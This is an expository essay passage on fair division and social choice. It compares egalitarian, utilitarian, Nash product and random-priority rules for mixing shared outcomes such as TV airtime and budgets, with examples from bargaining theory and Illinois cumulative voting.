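Dividing a cake allows mixing, as in the television example, but nobody else can eat a slice that one person has eaten. If n people have equal claims and each wants as much cake as possible, the egalitarian rule gives each person 1/n of it. Any k people with identical preferences get k/n between them, so a larger group gets more.

The invariance proof does not apply to the cake, because it requires the old utilities to remain achievable after the duplicate arrives. They remain achievable in the television example, since the duplicate has the same utility as the original. But if two people each have half of the cake, a third cannot also have half.

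The same holds when people want different things. *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) studies how to divide several goods among people who value a bundle at the sum of the values of its goods. Its version of the egalitarian rule expresses each person's utility as a fraction of what she would get from owning everything, then applies leximin.

One of their examples has three goods and four people. Three of the people want one good each, all different, and the fourth likes all three goods equally. The egalitarian rule gives the fourth person half of every good, so everybody has a utility of 1/2.

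If we add a duplicate of the person who wants only the first good, everyone gets the same utility, t. The four people who each want only one good take t units of it. The flexible person receives the remaining 3 − 4t units, which give her a utility of (3 − 4t)/3. Setting this equal to t gives t = 3/7. The duplicated pair now hold 6/7 of the first good, up from the 1/2 that the original person held alone, and everyone else's utility has dropped from 1/2 to 3/7.

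Bogomolnaia and Moulin note that when the egalitarian rule divides goods among n people, it guarantees each person at least 1/n of the value she places on all the goods together. The guarantees of k identical people add up because their bundles do not overlap, so together they hold goods that they value at k/n of the whole or more. A television channel that follows the egalitarian rule also guarantees each of its n residents a utility of at least 1/n. But k sports fans watch the same hours of sport, so the channel can meet all their guarantees with 1/n of the airtime.

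### Copies at the bargaining table

By the 1970s, economists who study bargaining had noticed that the effect of a copy depends on what the copy does. A bargaining problem consists of the lists of utilities that the players can reach by agreement and the utilities they get if they fail to agree, usually set at zero. The *Nash solution* is the list whose utilities have the largest product, and the Nash product rule applies it to mixtures. The *egalitarian solution* gives all players the highest equal utility they can reach.

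Suppose two players divide one unit, so that player 1 gets x and player 2 gets 1 − x. Both solutions give each player one half. Now replace player 1 with p copies and player 2 with q copies.

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, used copies who each enjoy the full utility of the original. The product of all the utilities is then

xᵖ × (1 − x)^q.

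As in the television example, the product is largest where p/x = q/(1 − x), so x = p/(p + q). The egalitarian solution gives each side one half, whatever p and q are. With 90 copies against 10, the larger side gets 90 per cent under the Nash solution and 50 per cent under the egalitarian one.

Kalai wanted to explain a family of solutions in which one player has more bargaining power than the other. He proved that the solutions that meet all of Nash's conditions except symmetry are exactly those that arise from copying players under the ordinary Nash solution, so unequal power in a two-person bargain is mathematically the same as unequal numbers of players. *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989), a book chapter by Thomson and Lensberg, adds that some of these solutions arise only as limits of such copying, because a ratio of powers such as 1 to √2 is not a ratio of whole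 numbers, though larger and larger groups of copies can approach it.

Thomson had questioned this kind of copying in *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986). According to a published review of that paper, he showed that Kalai's definition restricts agents so much that it suits only a state-controlled economy. In Thomson's version, a player's copies can divide that player's utility among themselves in any way.

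The Nash solution gives the same answer for these copies. If the p copies share x equally and the q copies share 1 − x equally, the product is (x/p)ᵖ × ((1 − x)/q)^q. That is Kalai's product multiplied by a constant, so its maximum is again at x = p/(p + q). The egalitarian answer changes because all p + q copies must now get the same amount, 1/(p + q). Player 1's side therefore gets p/(p + q) in total, as it does under the Nash solution.

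A third solution, which Kalai proposed with Meir Smorodinsky, gives each player a utility in proportion to the most she could get from any agreement. Kalai noted that his kind of copying does not affect it. In the example, every copy could get at most 1, so they all get equal utilities and each side gets one half. When copies divide the original's utility instead, each of the p + q copies could get at most the whole unit, so they all get equal amounts and the larger side gets more in total. Thomson used this second kind of copying to show that duplication can change the solution.

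The table lists what player 1's side gets from the unit.

| Solution | Each copy enjoys the original's utility | Copies divide the original's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | p/(p + q) | p/(p + q) |
| Egalitarian | 1/2 | p/(p + q) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | p/(p + q) |

*Replication invariance on NTU games* (Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo, 2001) distinguishes "conflictual" from "non-conflictual" replication. The names fit the two columns, since copies who must divide something are in conflict with each other, while Kalai's copies are not. The paper extends both kinds of copying from pure bargaining to games in which smaller coalitions can also reach agreements.

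Many shared goods lie between the two columns. A swimming pool is less pleasant when it is crowded, but a second swimmer doesn't halve the first one's enjoyment. One simple way to represent crowding is to suppose that when a side with p members gets x, each member's utility is x divided by p^β. The number β is 0 if members do not get in each other's way at all and 1 if they have to divide x between them. The egalitarian solution sets x/p^β equal to (1 − x)/q^β, which gives

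x = p^β / (p^β + q^β).

With 90 people against 10, the egalitarian solution gives the larger side 50 per cent if β = 0, 75 per cent if β = 1/2 and 90 per cent if β = 1. The Nash solution gives it 90 per cent in every case, because crowding only multiplies the Nash product by a constant. The egalitarian solution therefore gives more weight to numbers the more each extra person reduces what the others on the same side enjoy.

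Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a similar formula without assuming anything about crowding. They start from general conditions on how a solution should behave when groups bargain with each other. In the solutions that meet these conditions, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant power α ≥ 0. Size has no effect if α = 0, and bargaining power is proportional to size if α = 1. The conditions don't determine α, whereas in the crowding example the nature of the good determines β.

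## What happens to minorities of different sizes under the egalitarian rule?

When a group can mix outcomes that everyone experiences together, a minority's share under the egalitarian rule depends on how divided the rest of the group is, not on the minority's own size. One dissenter facing a united majority does very well, while forty people who agree with each other do very badly if the other sixty agree on nothing.

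### What every agent is sure to get

A rule satisfies *individual fair share* if it always gives each agent in a group of n a utility of at least 1/n. Bogomolnaia and colleagues introduced the condition to the like-or-dislike model, and similar guarantees for dividing a cake go back to the 1940s. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues motivate the condition by supposing that each agent has an equal share of the decision power and would use it for an outcome she likes.

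The egalitarian rule gives every agent a utility of at least 1/n, where n is the number of agents. Suppose each agent names one outcome she likes, and each nomination carries a share of 1/n, so that an outcome with five nominations gets 5/n. Every agent then has a utility of at least 1/n. The egalitarian mixture makes the lowest utility as high as possible, so it also gives every agent at least 1/n.

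No rule can guarantee every agent a utility above 1/n in every group of n agents. If each agent likes only one outcome and no two like the same one, their utilities add up to at most 1, so at least one agent gets 1/n or less.

The floor is often much higher, because one outcome can serve many people. If everyone likes at least one of s outcomes, an equal split among those s gives everyone at least 1/s. A channel with three types of programme can therefore give each viewer at least a third of the airtime, however large the town, if every viewer likes at least one type. The utilitarian rule doesn't guarantee this. It fails even *positive share*, the requirement that everyone get more than zero, which Aziz and colleagues treat as a minimal condition of fairness in their 2026 paper on budget division.

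### Three towns of a hundred people

Suppose some viewers form a *bloc*, meaning that they have identical preferences, and nobody else likes anything the bloc likes. The other viewers have r different tastes, which also have nothing in common. As with sport, music and chess, the egalitarian rule gives each of the r + 1 camps an equal share, so the bloc gets

1/(r + 1),

whatever its size.

A natural benchmark is division in proportion to group size. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a city that divides money among sports clubs. If each resident approves only one club, it seems desirable for each club's share to be proportional to its number of supporters. The table compares this benchmark with the two rules for three towns of 100 viewers.

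| Town | Camp | Egalitarian rule | In proportion to numbers | Utilitarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 against 1 | the 99 | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| | the lone dissenter | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| 60 against 40 | the 60 | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| | the 40 | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| 40 against 60 separate tastes | the 40 | 1.6% | 40% | 100% |
| | each of the 60 | 1.6% | 1% | 0 |

The third town has 61 camps, so each gets 1/61 of the airtime. The sixty scattered viewers together get more than 98 per cent of the schedule, but each enjoys only 1/61 of it. The forty who agree also get only 1/61, even though a single programme could make them all happy.

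The benchmark gives a camp of k people k/n of the airtime, while the egalitarian rule gives it 1/(r + 1). The egalitarian share is larger exactly when k is below n/(r + 1), the average camp size. In the second town the average is 50, so the camp of forty gains from the egalitarian rule and the camp of sixty loses. In the third town the average is about 1.6, so the camp of forty loses heavily and each single viewer gains a little.

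The utilitarian column matches simple majority rule in the first two towns but not in the third, where the forty get everything despite being a minority. The utilitarian rule ignores everyone who dislikes the most popular programme, and in the third town those people are the majority.

### When the others overlap

The formula assumes that the other viewers have nothing in common with each other. To drop that assumption, let t be the highest utility that all of them could reach if they had the whole schedule to themselves. If the bloc gets a share x, the worst-off of the others can get at most (1 − x)t. The egalitarian rule makes the lower of x and (1 − x)t as high as possible, so it sets them equal, which gives

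x = t/(1 + t).

If the others have r separate tastes, t is 1/r and the formula again gives 1/(r + 1). If they all like some programme in common, t is 1 and the bloc gets half of the schedule. A bloc that shares no tastes with the rest of the town never gets more than half, even if 99 viewers in 100 belong to it.

The bloc's share of the airtime can therefore change when other people become more tolerant. If the sixty scattered viewers keep their separate favourites but also come to like the news, the forty's share rises from 1.6 to 50 per cent, although their own preferences have not changed.

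The forty would still get a bad result if they were not exact copies of each other. Suppose each of them likes sport and also one programme that nobody else in town likes. Giving everyone something would still take 61 separate shares, because sport serves all forty and each extra programme serves only one person. Sport would get 1/61, and the extra programmes would get nothing.

### Does the rule really offer no protection to sizable minorities?

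Aziz and colleagues conclude in *Fair mixing* that the egalitarian rule "offers no protection to sizable minorities" because it ignores duplicates. Taken literally, this is too strong, since the forty in the second town get more than their proportional share and every member of any minority gets at least the individual guarantee.

The verdict is accurate as a statement about what size adds. For a given list of tastes in the town, a larger bloc gets exactly what a smaller one would. A bloc that knows only its own size k and the size n of the group can count on very little. The n − k others have at most n − k further tastes, so n − k + 1 outcomes are enough to give everyone something they like, and the bloc gets at least

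1/(n − k + 1).

The bloc gets no more than this guarantee if the others all like different things. The table compares the guarantee with the bloc's proportion of a group of 100.

| Size of the bloc | Proportion of the group | Guaranteed by the egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 25 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 75 | 75% | 3.8% |
| 90 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 99 | 99% | 50% |

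The guarantee rises with the size of the bloc only because a larger bloc leaves fewer people to disagree with it. A bloc of half the group can do worst relative to its size. In a group of 100, a bloc of 50 may get about a twenty-fifth of its proportional share. Even a majority of 75 can end up with less than 4 per cent of the total.

Individual fair share doesn't rule out any of these outcomes, since every viewer in all three towns gets at least 1 per cent. *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* (Duddy, 2015) argues that the fairness criterion of Bogomolnaia and colleagues permits unfair mechanisms, and proposes a guarantee that also covers subgroups, such as a social class or an ethnic group. The egalitarian rule fails another such guarantee, *unanimous fair share*, which gives a bloc of k people at least k/n.

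How much a bloc can lose depends on the number of options. An equal split among m options gives everyone at least 1/m, so the egalitarian rule can't leave any bloc with less. If a channel has ten types of programme, every bloc gets at least 10 per cent of the airtime, even in a city of a million. But a very large bloc may get no more than that. If 991 of 1,000 viewers like only sport and the other nine each like a different one of the nine other types, sport gets a tenth of the airtime and the types liked by the other nine viewers get the rest.

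The 2026 paper on budget division reports a similar pattern for a more demanding standard, which also covers groups whose members agree on one outcome but differ on others. Under the egalitarian rule, the worst shortfall from that standard grows in proportion to the number of options. Under the utilitarian rule, the shortfall has no limit because a group can get nothing. The egalitarian rule is therefore safest for large groups when there are few options.

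### Staying at home

A voter whose tastes somebody else shares can skip an egalitarian vote without changing the result. Two conditions describe what voting should do for the voter:

- *Participation*: an agent never gets less by voting than she would get if she stayed at home.
- *Strict participation*: an agent always gets more by voting, unless her utility would already be 1 without her vote.

Some well-known voting rules violate participation, a failure called the no-show paradox, but the egalitarian rule satisfies it. Suppose Ann would be better off staying home. Let V be the list of everyone's utilities, including hers, if she stays home, and let U be the list if she votes. Among the other agents, V is at least as good as U by leximin, because the rule chose V when only they voted.

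Now put Ann back into both lists with her utility from V. Adding the same number to two lists never changes how leximin ranks them, so V is still at least as good. Replacing Ann's entry in the other list by her true, lower utility from U makes that list worse. V therefore beats U, although the rule chose U when Ann voted, which is a contradiction. (In the earlier example with four viewers, the ranking changed because the duplicate added different numbers to the two lists.)

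But the egalitarian rule fails strict participation whenever an agent who isn't fully satisfied has a duplicate. In the town with 59 sport fans, 40 music fans and one chess player, 97 of the 100 residents could abstain and each type of programme would still get a third. The utilitarian rule fails strict participation too, because a single vote for music changes nothing when sport is far ahead.

Aziz and colleagues worry that voters who feel disenfranchised will stay at home or hand in blank ballots, so that the vote misrepresents opinion in the town. The egalitarian rule ignores how many people share each taste, so missing votes change the outcome only if a taste disappears from the ballots altogether. If each of the 59 sport fans stays at home expecting another to vote, sport drops from a third of the airtime to nothing.

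Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma, and it is slightly worse for large groups. Suppose that the effort of voting is 1 per cent as bad for each fan as losing sport, that everyone else in town votes, and that all fans vote with the same probability. In equilibrium, each fan is indifferent between voting and staying at home, so the probability that none of the other 58 votes must be 1 per cent. Each fan then votes with a probability of about 7.6 per cent. On average four or five of the 59 turn up, and the chance that nobody does is about 0.9 per cent. With only two fans, each would vote with a probability of 99 per cent, and the chance that neither did would be 0.01 per cent.

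### The price of agreeing

Aziz and colleagues state a further condition for societies that split into separate camps. In such a society, every agent and every outcome has a colour, and each agent likes only outcomes of her own colour. A rule satisfies *decentralisation* if a red agent's utility does not depend on which green outcomes the green agents like, though it may depend on how many green agents there are.

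The example has three agents and three outcomes. At the start, agent 1 likes only a, agent 2 only b and agent 3 only c, and both the egalitarian and utilitarian rules give each outcome a third. Then agent 3 comes to like b as well as c. Agent 1 is one colour and agents 2 and 3 are the other, so under decentralisation agent 1 should still have a third.

| Rule, after agent 3 comes to like b | a | b | c | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3 |
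|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 each |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 each |
| Nash product | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 each |

Both rules from the original example fail, in opposite directions. When the other two agents agree, the utilitarian rule leaves agent 1 with nothing, while the egalitarian rule raises her share from 1/3 to 1/2.

Agents 2 and 3 are also better off than before, since each had a utility of 1/3 and now has 1/2. However, their joint share of the schedule falls from two thirds to one half. Under the Nash product rule they would keep the two thirds, and each would have a utility of 2/3. Because they agree, the same part of the schedule now satisfies both of them, and the egalitarian rule gives some of the share this frees up to the agent outside their group, who did nothing to free it.

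The effect is large in bigger groups. Suppose 20 of a channel's 100 viewers speak a minority language and all like the same programme in it, while the other 80 watch only programmes in the majority language. The minority's airtime then depends on the majority's internal quarrels:

| Separate tastes among the 80 | Airtime for the minority language |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 80 | 1.2% |

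Divisions within the minority instead increase its share. If the majority is united and the twenty split into four tastes, programmes in the minority language get four fifths of the schedule rather than half, although each minority speaker's utility drops from 1/2 to 1/5. Each distinct taste counts as one claim, so a camp that wants a larger share may be tempted to exaggerate its internal differences.

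Every clone-invariant rule has this failure if it treats all agents alike, treats all outcomes alike and gives nothing to outcomes that nobody likes. At the start of the example, three agents like a, b and c respectively, so by symmetry each has a utility of 1/3. If agent 3 switches entirely from c to b, she becomes a duplicate of agent 2, and a clone-invariant rule must choose as if she were absent. Symmetry between the two remaining agents then gives agent 1 a utility of 1/2. Under decentralisation, agent 1 would still have 1/3, because only the other camp's tastes have changed.

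## Which guarantees and rules protect a group in proportion to its size?

If n people each control an equal share of a decision, s people who agree can together control s/n of it. Elections used this idea long before anyone studied mixtures. Under *cumulative voting*, each voter has several votes and may spread them over several candidates or give them all to one. Blair (1958), in *Cumulative Voting*, calls it a rough method of proportional representation, perhaps more familiar to Americans from electing company boards than legislators. Illinois, the only state to elect legislators this way, adopted the system for its House of Representatives in 1870 and abolished it in 1980.

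### Pooling votes in Illinois

After the Civil War, Republicans dominated the north of Illinois and Democrats the south. According to Illinois Issues' *History of cumulative voting, 1870-1970*, only 8 of the 60 Republicans in the House of 1867 came from the southern half of the state, and only 5 of the 25 Democrats came from the northern half. To remedy this, a committee chaired by Joseph Medill, the owner of the *Chicago Tribune*, proposed that each district elect three representatives and that each voter have three votes to distribute as they liked.

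Suppose a district has three seats and 100 voters with three votes each. If 26 voters give all their votes to one candidate, that candidate gets 78. The other 74 voters have 222 votes, and if they spread these evenly over three candidates, each gets 74, so the 26 win a seat. If the split were 25 to 75, all four candidates would tie at 75. A minority therefore needs just over a quarter of the voters to be sure of a seat. FairVote's *Illinois' Drive to Revive Cumulative Voting* gives a similar figure of close to 25 per cent.

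The system did what Medill wanted. In the first election under it, 36 of the 67 Democrats elected came from the north and 23 of the 86 Republicans came from the south. In 1928, Herbert Hoover won 57 per cent of the state's presidential vote. Republicans took 60 per cent of the Illinois House that year, but 79 per cent of the state's seats in Congress, which came from single-member districts.

Smaller groups gained little. In 1906 the Prohibition, Socialist and Labor parties together won 15 per cent of the votes for the House but only three seats, less than 2 per cent of the total. Large parties also had to guess how many candidates to nominate. Each voter had three votes and could split them equally between candidates. If a party with 55 of the 100 voters ran three candidates, each would get 55 votes. A rival with 45 voters and two candidates could give each of them 67.5 votes and win two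 of the three seats. *Game Theory and Cumulative Voting in Illinois* (Sawyer and MacRae, 1962) applies game theory to the elections of 1902 to 1954. In practice the parties often avoided the risk. According to Illinois Issues, 55 per cent of the 510 House contests from 1916 to 1934 offered voters no choice, because three candidates stood for three seats.

In 1980, 68.7 per cent of Illinois voters approved the amendment that ended cumulative voting for the state House, according to Ballotpedia's *Illinois Reduce Size of House of Representatives and Eliminate Cumulative Voting Initiative*. The amendment also cut the House from 177 members to 118, so the result doesn't show what voters thought of cumulative voting alone.

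Seats come in whole numbers, so a group with less than a quarter of a district's voters could pool its votes and still win no seats. Airtime and money are easier to divide, and in a mixture even the smallest group's pooled shares can count in full.

### Four guarantees

In the like-or-dislike model, there are several ways to define what a group of s out of n agents should get for its pooled shares.

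- *Unanimous fair share*: if the members have identical preferences, each gets a utility of at least s/n.
- *Group fair share*: the outcomes that at least one member likes get a total share of at least s/n.
- *Average fair share*: if there is an outcome that all the members like, their average utility is at least s/n.
- *Core fair share*: the members cannot find a mixture that, run for only s/n of the time, would leave none of them worse off than now and at least one better off. (For the rest of the time they count on nothing.)

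A mixture meets a guarantee if the condition holds for every group. Duddy proposed the second guarantee, group fair share, under the name "proportional sharing". In a lottery, it gives every group of s of the n agents a probability of at least s/n that at least one member will like the result. A mixture meets group fair share exactly when one can split it into n equal payments, one from each agent, so that nobody pays for an outcome she dislikes. If such payments exist, the s members of a group together put s/n into outcomes that some member likes, so the guarantee holds. The converse follows from Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching people to things they accept.

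Suppose again that, in the town with forty sport fans and sixty people with separate tastes, each fan also likes one programme that nobody else likes. No two residents then have identical preferences, so unanimous fair share guarantees each fan only 1 per cent. Group fair share requires sport and the forty private programmes to get at least 40 per cent between them, but a schedule can satisfy it by giving each private programme 1 per cent and sport nothing. Because all forty like sport, average fair share requires their average utility to be at least 40 per cent.

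Core fair share lies between these results. At least one of the forty fans must have a utility of 40 per cent or more, since otherwise they would all gain by running sport for 40 per cent of the time. Without her, the other 39 could run sport for 39 per cent of the time, so at least one of them must have 39 per cent or more, and so on down to 1 per cent. The fans' average utility is therefore at least 20.5 per cent. Aziz and colleagues use this argument in their 2024 paper on payment schemes to prove that core fair share always guarantees at least half of what average fair share requires.

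Some of the guarantees imply others:

- Core fair share implies group fair share. Suppose the outcomes that some member of a group likes get a total share w below s/n. The group could take that part of the mixture, stretch it to fill the whole schedule, and run it for s/n of the time. This would multiply every member's utility by (s/n)/w, which is more than 1. (If all the members have a utility of zero, any outcome that one of them likes will do.)
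- Group fair share implies unanimous fair share, because identical agents all like the same outcomes.
- Average fair share implies unanimous fair share, because identical agents all have the average utility.
- Unanimous fair share implies individual fair share, since a single agent is a group of one.

Average fair share does not imply group fair share, as an example in Aziz and colleagues' *Fair mixing* shows. One agent likes only a, one likes a and b, one likes only b, and one likes only c. A mixture gives 35 per cent each to a and b and 30 per cent to c. The two agents who like a have utilities of 35 and 70 per cent, which average 52.5, more than the 50 they are due. The same holds for the two who like b. But the first three agents together are due 75 per cent, and the outcomes they like get only 70. If those three divided three quarters of the time equally between a and b, their utilities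 would rise to 37.5, 75 and 37.5 per cent, so core fair share fails too.

### What the guarantees demand of five agents

Moulin's five-agent example tests all four guarantees at once. Agent 1 likes only d, agent 2 likes c, d and e, agent 3 likes a and b, agent 4 likes a and c, and agent 5 likes b, d and e. The egalitarian rule gives a and d half each.

No two of these agents are identical, so unanimous fair share requires only that each get at least 1/5, which the egalitarian mixture easily provides. Group fair share also requires that b, c, d and e together get at least 3/5, because agents 1, 2 and 5 between them like everything except a. That leaves at most 2/5 for a, and the egalitarian mixture gives it more.

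Average fair share leaves only one possibility. Moulin writes out the two conditions that matter. Agents 1, 2 and 5 all like d, so their utilities must average at least 3/5, and agents 3 and 4 both like a, so theirs must average at least 2/5. Let a, b, c, d and e also stand for the outcomes' shares. The conditions become

b + c + 3d + 2e ≥ 9/5 and 2a + b + c ≥ 4/5.

The left-hand sides add up to twice the sum of all the shares, plus d. Since the shares sum to 1, this gives 2 + d ≥ 13/5, so d is at least 3/5. That leaves at most 2/5 for the other outcomes, and the second condition then holds only if a gets all of it. So the only mixture that meets average fair share is 2/5 for a and 3/5 for d.

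Core fair share is less strict than average fair share here. It allows 35 per cent for a, 15 for b and 50 for d. Agents 1, 2 and 5 could run d for 60 per cent of the time, but agent 5 already has 65 per cent and would lose by joining them. No other group has a better alternative either. Yet agents 1, 2 and 5 average 55 per cent, less than the 60 that average fair share requires.

The table shows what six rules choose, including four that the rest of this section explains.

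| Rule | Mixture | Utilities of agents 1 to 5 | Guarantees met here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | all d | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | none |
| Egalitarian | 1/2 a, 1/2 d | 0.5 each | unanimous |
| Random priority | 1/5 a, 1/6 b, 1/6 c, 7/15 d | 0.47, 0.63, 0.37, 0.37, 0.63 | unanimous, group |
| Conditional utilitarian | 1/5 a, 1/10 b, 1/10 c, 3/5 d | 0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 | unanimous, group |
| Nash product | 2/5 a, 3/5 d | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | all four |
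| Maximum payment | 2/5 a, 3/5 d | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | all four |

### Letting each agent spend her own share

The simplest way to make a group's size count is to draw one person at random and let her decide. A group of s people out of n then has an s/n chance of deciding. In the like-or-dislike model, the chosen person may like several outcomes equally, so the rule must also specify which of them she picks, and two rules do this differently.

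Under the *conditional utilitarian rule*, each agent controls 1/n of the mixture and gives it to the outcome with the most supporters among those she likes. If several tie, she splits her share equally among them. In the example, agents 1, 2 and 5 each give their fifth to d, which has three supporters. Agent 3 likes a and b, which have two supporters each, so she gives a tenth to each. Agent 4 likewise gives a tenth each to a and c.

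The *random priority rule* puts the agents in a random order. The first agent restricts the choice to outcomes she likes, the second restricts it further if she likes any of those that remain, and so on. An agent who likes none of the remaining outcomes has no say. The mixture gives each outcome the probability that this procedure ends with it. In the example, b wins in two kinds of order:

- Agent 3 comes first and agent 5 comes before agent 4. Agent 3 leaves a and b, and agent 5 picks b. The probability is 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10.
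- Agent 5 comes first and agent 3 comes before agents 1 and 2. Agent 5 leaves b, d and e, and agent 3 picks b. The probability is 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15.

These add up to the 1/6 in the table.

The conditional utilitarian rule and random priority both meet unanimous fair share. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, s identical agents put s/n of the mixture on outcomes that all of them like. Under random priority, one of the s agents comes first with probability s/n, and the result is then an outcome that all of them like. Similar reasoning shows that both rules meet group fair share. Both also satisfy strict participation, and neither can be manipulated.

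The drawback of both rules is that they are wasteful. In the example, both give b and c positive shares, but if the group moved 10 points each from b and c to a and d, agent 1 would gain 10 points and nobody would lose. Agents 3 and 4 also miss a chance to cooperate. Together they control 2/5 and both like a, but each gives half of her share to something the other dislikes, so both get 0.3 instead of 0.4.

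Aziz and colleagues show that the conditional utilitarian rule never gives lower total utility than random priority. They also show that whenever random priority produces a mixture that nobody could improve without harming someone else, so does the conditional utilitarian rule. In their example, six agents each like one of two popular outcomes and one of three less popular ones, and each combination occurs once. Each popular outcome therefore has three supporters, and each less popular one has two. The conditional utilitarian rule splits the schedule between the two popular outcomes, so everyone gets 1/2. Under random priority, the first agent narrows the choice to the two outcomes they like, and the next agent who likes either of them decides between them. That agent picks the less popular outcome with probability 1/3, so the less popular outcomes get a third of the schedule and everyone's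 utility drops to 4/9.

Aziz and colleagues also bound how bad the conditional utilitarian rule can be. For n agents, no other mixture can multiply everybody's utility by more than 1/ε, where

ε = 1/n + 3(1 − n^(−1/3)) / n^(1/3).

This allows a factor of at most 1.4 for 27 agents and 3.7 for 1,000. Random priority has no such reassuring bound, and its exact shares are very hard to compute. Twenty agents, for example, can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways. The rule can still be run as a lottery by drawing a single order, but a city that wants to divide a budget needs the shares themselves.

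### Why the Nash product rule meets all four guarantees

Two short proofs in *Fair mixing* show that the Nash product rule meets average and core fair share, and therefore the other two guarantees.

Both start from the condition that makes the sum of the logarithms of the agents' utilities as large as possible. Let U(i) be agent i's utility under the Nash mixture. It is positive for everyone, because a single zero would make the product zero. Let V(i) be her utility under any other mixture. If the group replaces a tiny fraction of the Nash mixture with the other one, the sum of the logarithms changes at the rate

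Σ (V(i) − U(i)) / U(i).

This cannot be positive, since the sum is already as large as possible. Each of the n terms equals V(i)/U(i) − 1, so

Σ V(i)/U(i) ≤ n

for every mixture the group could choose. The condition limits how much the group as a whole can gain when each person's gain is measured relative to what she has.

For average fair share, take a group S of s agents who all like some outcome a. If a got the whole schedule, each of them would have V(i) = 1, so the condition says that the sum of 1/U(i) over S is at most n. Cauchy's inequality states that, for positive numbers, the sum of the numbers times the sum of their reciprocals is at least the square of how many there are. Applied to the utilities in S, it gives

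(sum of U(i) over S) × (sum of 1/U(i) over S) ≥ s².

The second factor is at most n, so the first is at least s²/n. Dividing by s shows that the average utility in S is at least s/n.

For core fair share, suppose a group S of s members could do better by running some mixture for s/n of the time, where the mixture gives each member i utility V(i). Then (s/n) × V(i) would be at least U(i) for every member and larger for at least one. Each ratio V(i)/U(i) would be at least n/s, with at least one strictly larger, so the s ratios would add up to more than n, which the condition rules out.

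Agents can also reach the Nash mixture by distributing their own shares, as in the conditional utilitarian rule, and then revising. The process starts from any mixture that gives every outcome a positive share. In each round, each agent divides her 1/n among the outcomes she likes, in proportion to their current shares, and the total each outcome receives becomes its new share. Aziz and colleagues trace this process to Thomas Cover's 1984 proposal for choosing an investment portfolio, and note that a 2022 paper proved that it leads to the Nash mixture. In the five-agent example, if each outcome starts at 1/5, the shares after one round are 20 per cent for a, 16.7 each for b and c, 33.3 for d and 13.3 for e. Further rounds drive b, c and e towards zero, and agents 3 and 4, who failed to cooperate under the conditional utilitarian rule, both end up putting their shares on a.

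### How much total utility the rules give up

Aziz and colleagues compared the rules on ordinary cases by running simulations with 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 agents and six different numbers of outcomes. For each of the 36 combinations, they drew 100 profiles of random preferences and divided the total utility under each rule by the highest possible total. They ran random priority with at most 10 agents because it became too slow.

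The table gives the results for 10 agents and 10 outcomes, followed by the lowest figures among all the sizes tested.

| Rule | Average, 10 by 10 | Worst profile, 10 by 10 | Lowest average at any size | Worst profile at any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 95.9% | 86.0% | 91.4% | 73.3% |
| Nash product | 90.9% | 78.4% | 87.7% | 69.5% |
| Random priority | 89.7% | 81.2% | 88.4% | 70.0% |
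| Egalitarian | 76.4% | 42.5% | 74.8% | 36.3% |

The egalitarian rule does worst throughout, as expected of the rule furthest from the utilitarian one. Aziz and colleagues report that its worst cases deteriorate rapidly as the numbers of agents and outcomes grow, but their figures show this only for very small groups. With three agents, the worst case falls from 75 per cent with three outcomes to 37 per cent with twenty. With twenty agents, it stays between 55 and 65 per cent for every number of outcomes tested.

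A rule can score low because it serves people outside the majority, or because it is inefficient, meaning that another mixture could help one agent without harming any other. The egalitarian and Nash product rules are always efficient, so their shortfall in the table comes only from serving people outside the majority. In the town with 59 sport fans, 40 music fans and one chess player, the Nash product rule reaches 86 per cent of the utilitarian maximum, and the egalitarian rule 56 per cent. For the conditional utilitarian and random priority rules, inefficiency may account for some of the shortfall.

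The simulations also provide little evidence about blocs. Every ballot was equally likely, so with 10 outcomes about five in six groups of twenty would contain no duplicate ballots. Real towns have blocs based on party, language and neighbourhood, so the egalitarian rule's disregard for bloc size matters more there.

### What is awkward about the Nash product rule

The strongest guarantees come with some odd behaviour. First, the best shares may be irrational numbers, which no fraction can express exactly. Suppose there are three outcomes and five agents, of whom one likes only a, one likes a and b, one likes only b, one likes b and c, and one likes only c. The Nash mixture gives b a share of 1/√5, about 44.7 per cent, and a and c about 27.6 per cent each. This hardly matters for a broadcaster, since a computer can get as close as needed, but Aziz and colleagues point out that even experts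 find it hard to verify a Nash result by hand, and that the check would do little to convince a layperson.

A second defect is that an outcome can lose by gaining a supporter. Rules without this defect are *monotonic*. Suppose a channel with 200 viewers offers film, sport, news and music. The viewers' tastes are:

- film and news: 33 viewers
- film and music: 33 viewers
- sport and news: 66 viewers
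- sport and music: 66 viewers
- film only: 1 viewer
- news and music: 1 viewer

The Nash product rule gives sport 49 per cent of the airtime and film, news and music 17 per cent each. If the viewer who liked only film starts to like sport as well, sport drops to 41.7 per cent, film drops to 8.3, and news and music rise to 25 each.

The film fan was the only viewer who depended entirely on film. Now that this viewer also likes sport, the rule cuts film and gives the other film viewers more news and music to compensate. The sport viewers also like the extra news and music, so they need less sport. Sport therefore gets less after gaining a supporter, which a sports club would find hard to accept.

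The third defect is that merging two districts can leave an outcome with a smaller share than it had in either one. In an example from the 2024 paper, the Nash product rule gives outcome *a* 60 per cent in one district and 60.8 per cent in another, but only 55.8 per cent if the two districts vote together.

### The maximum payment rule

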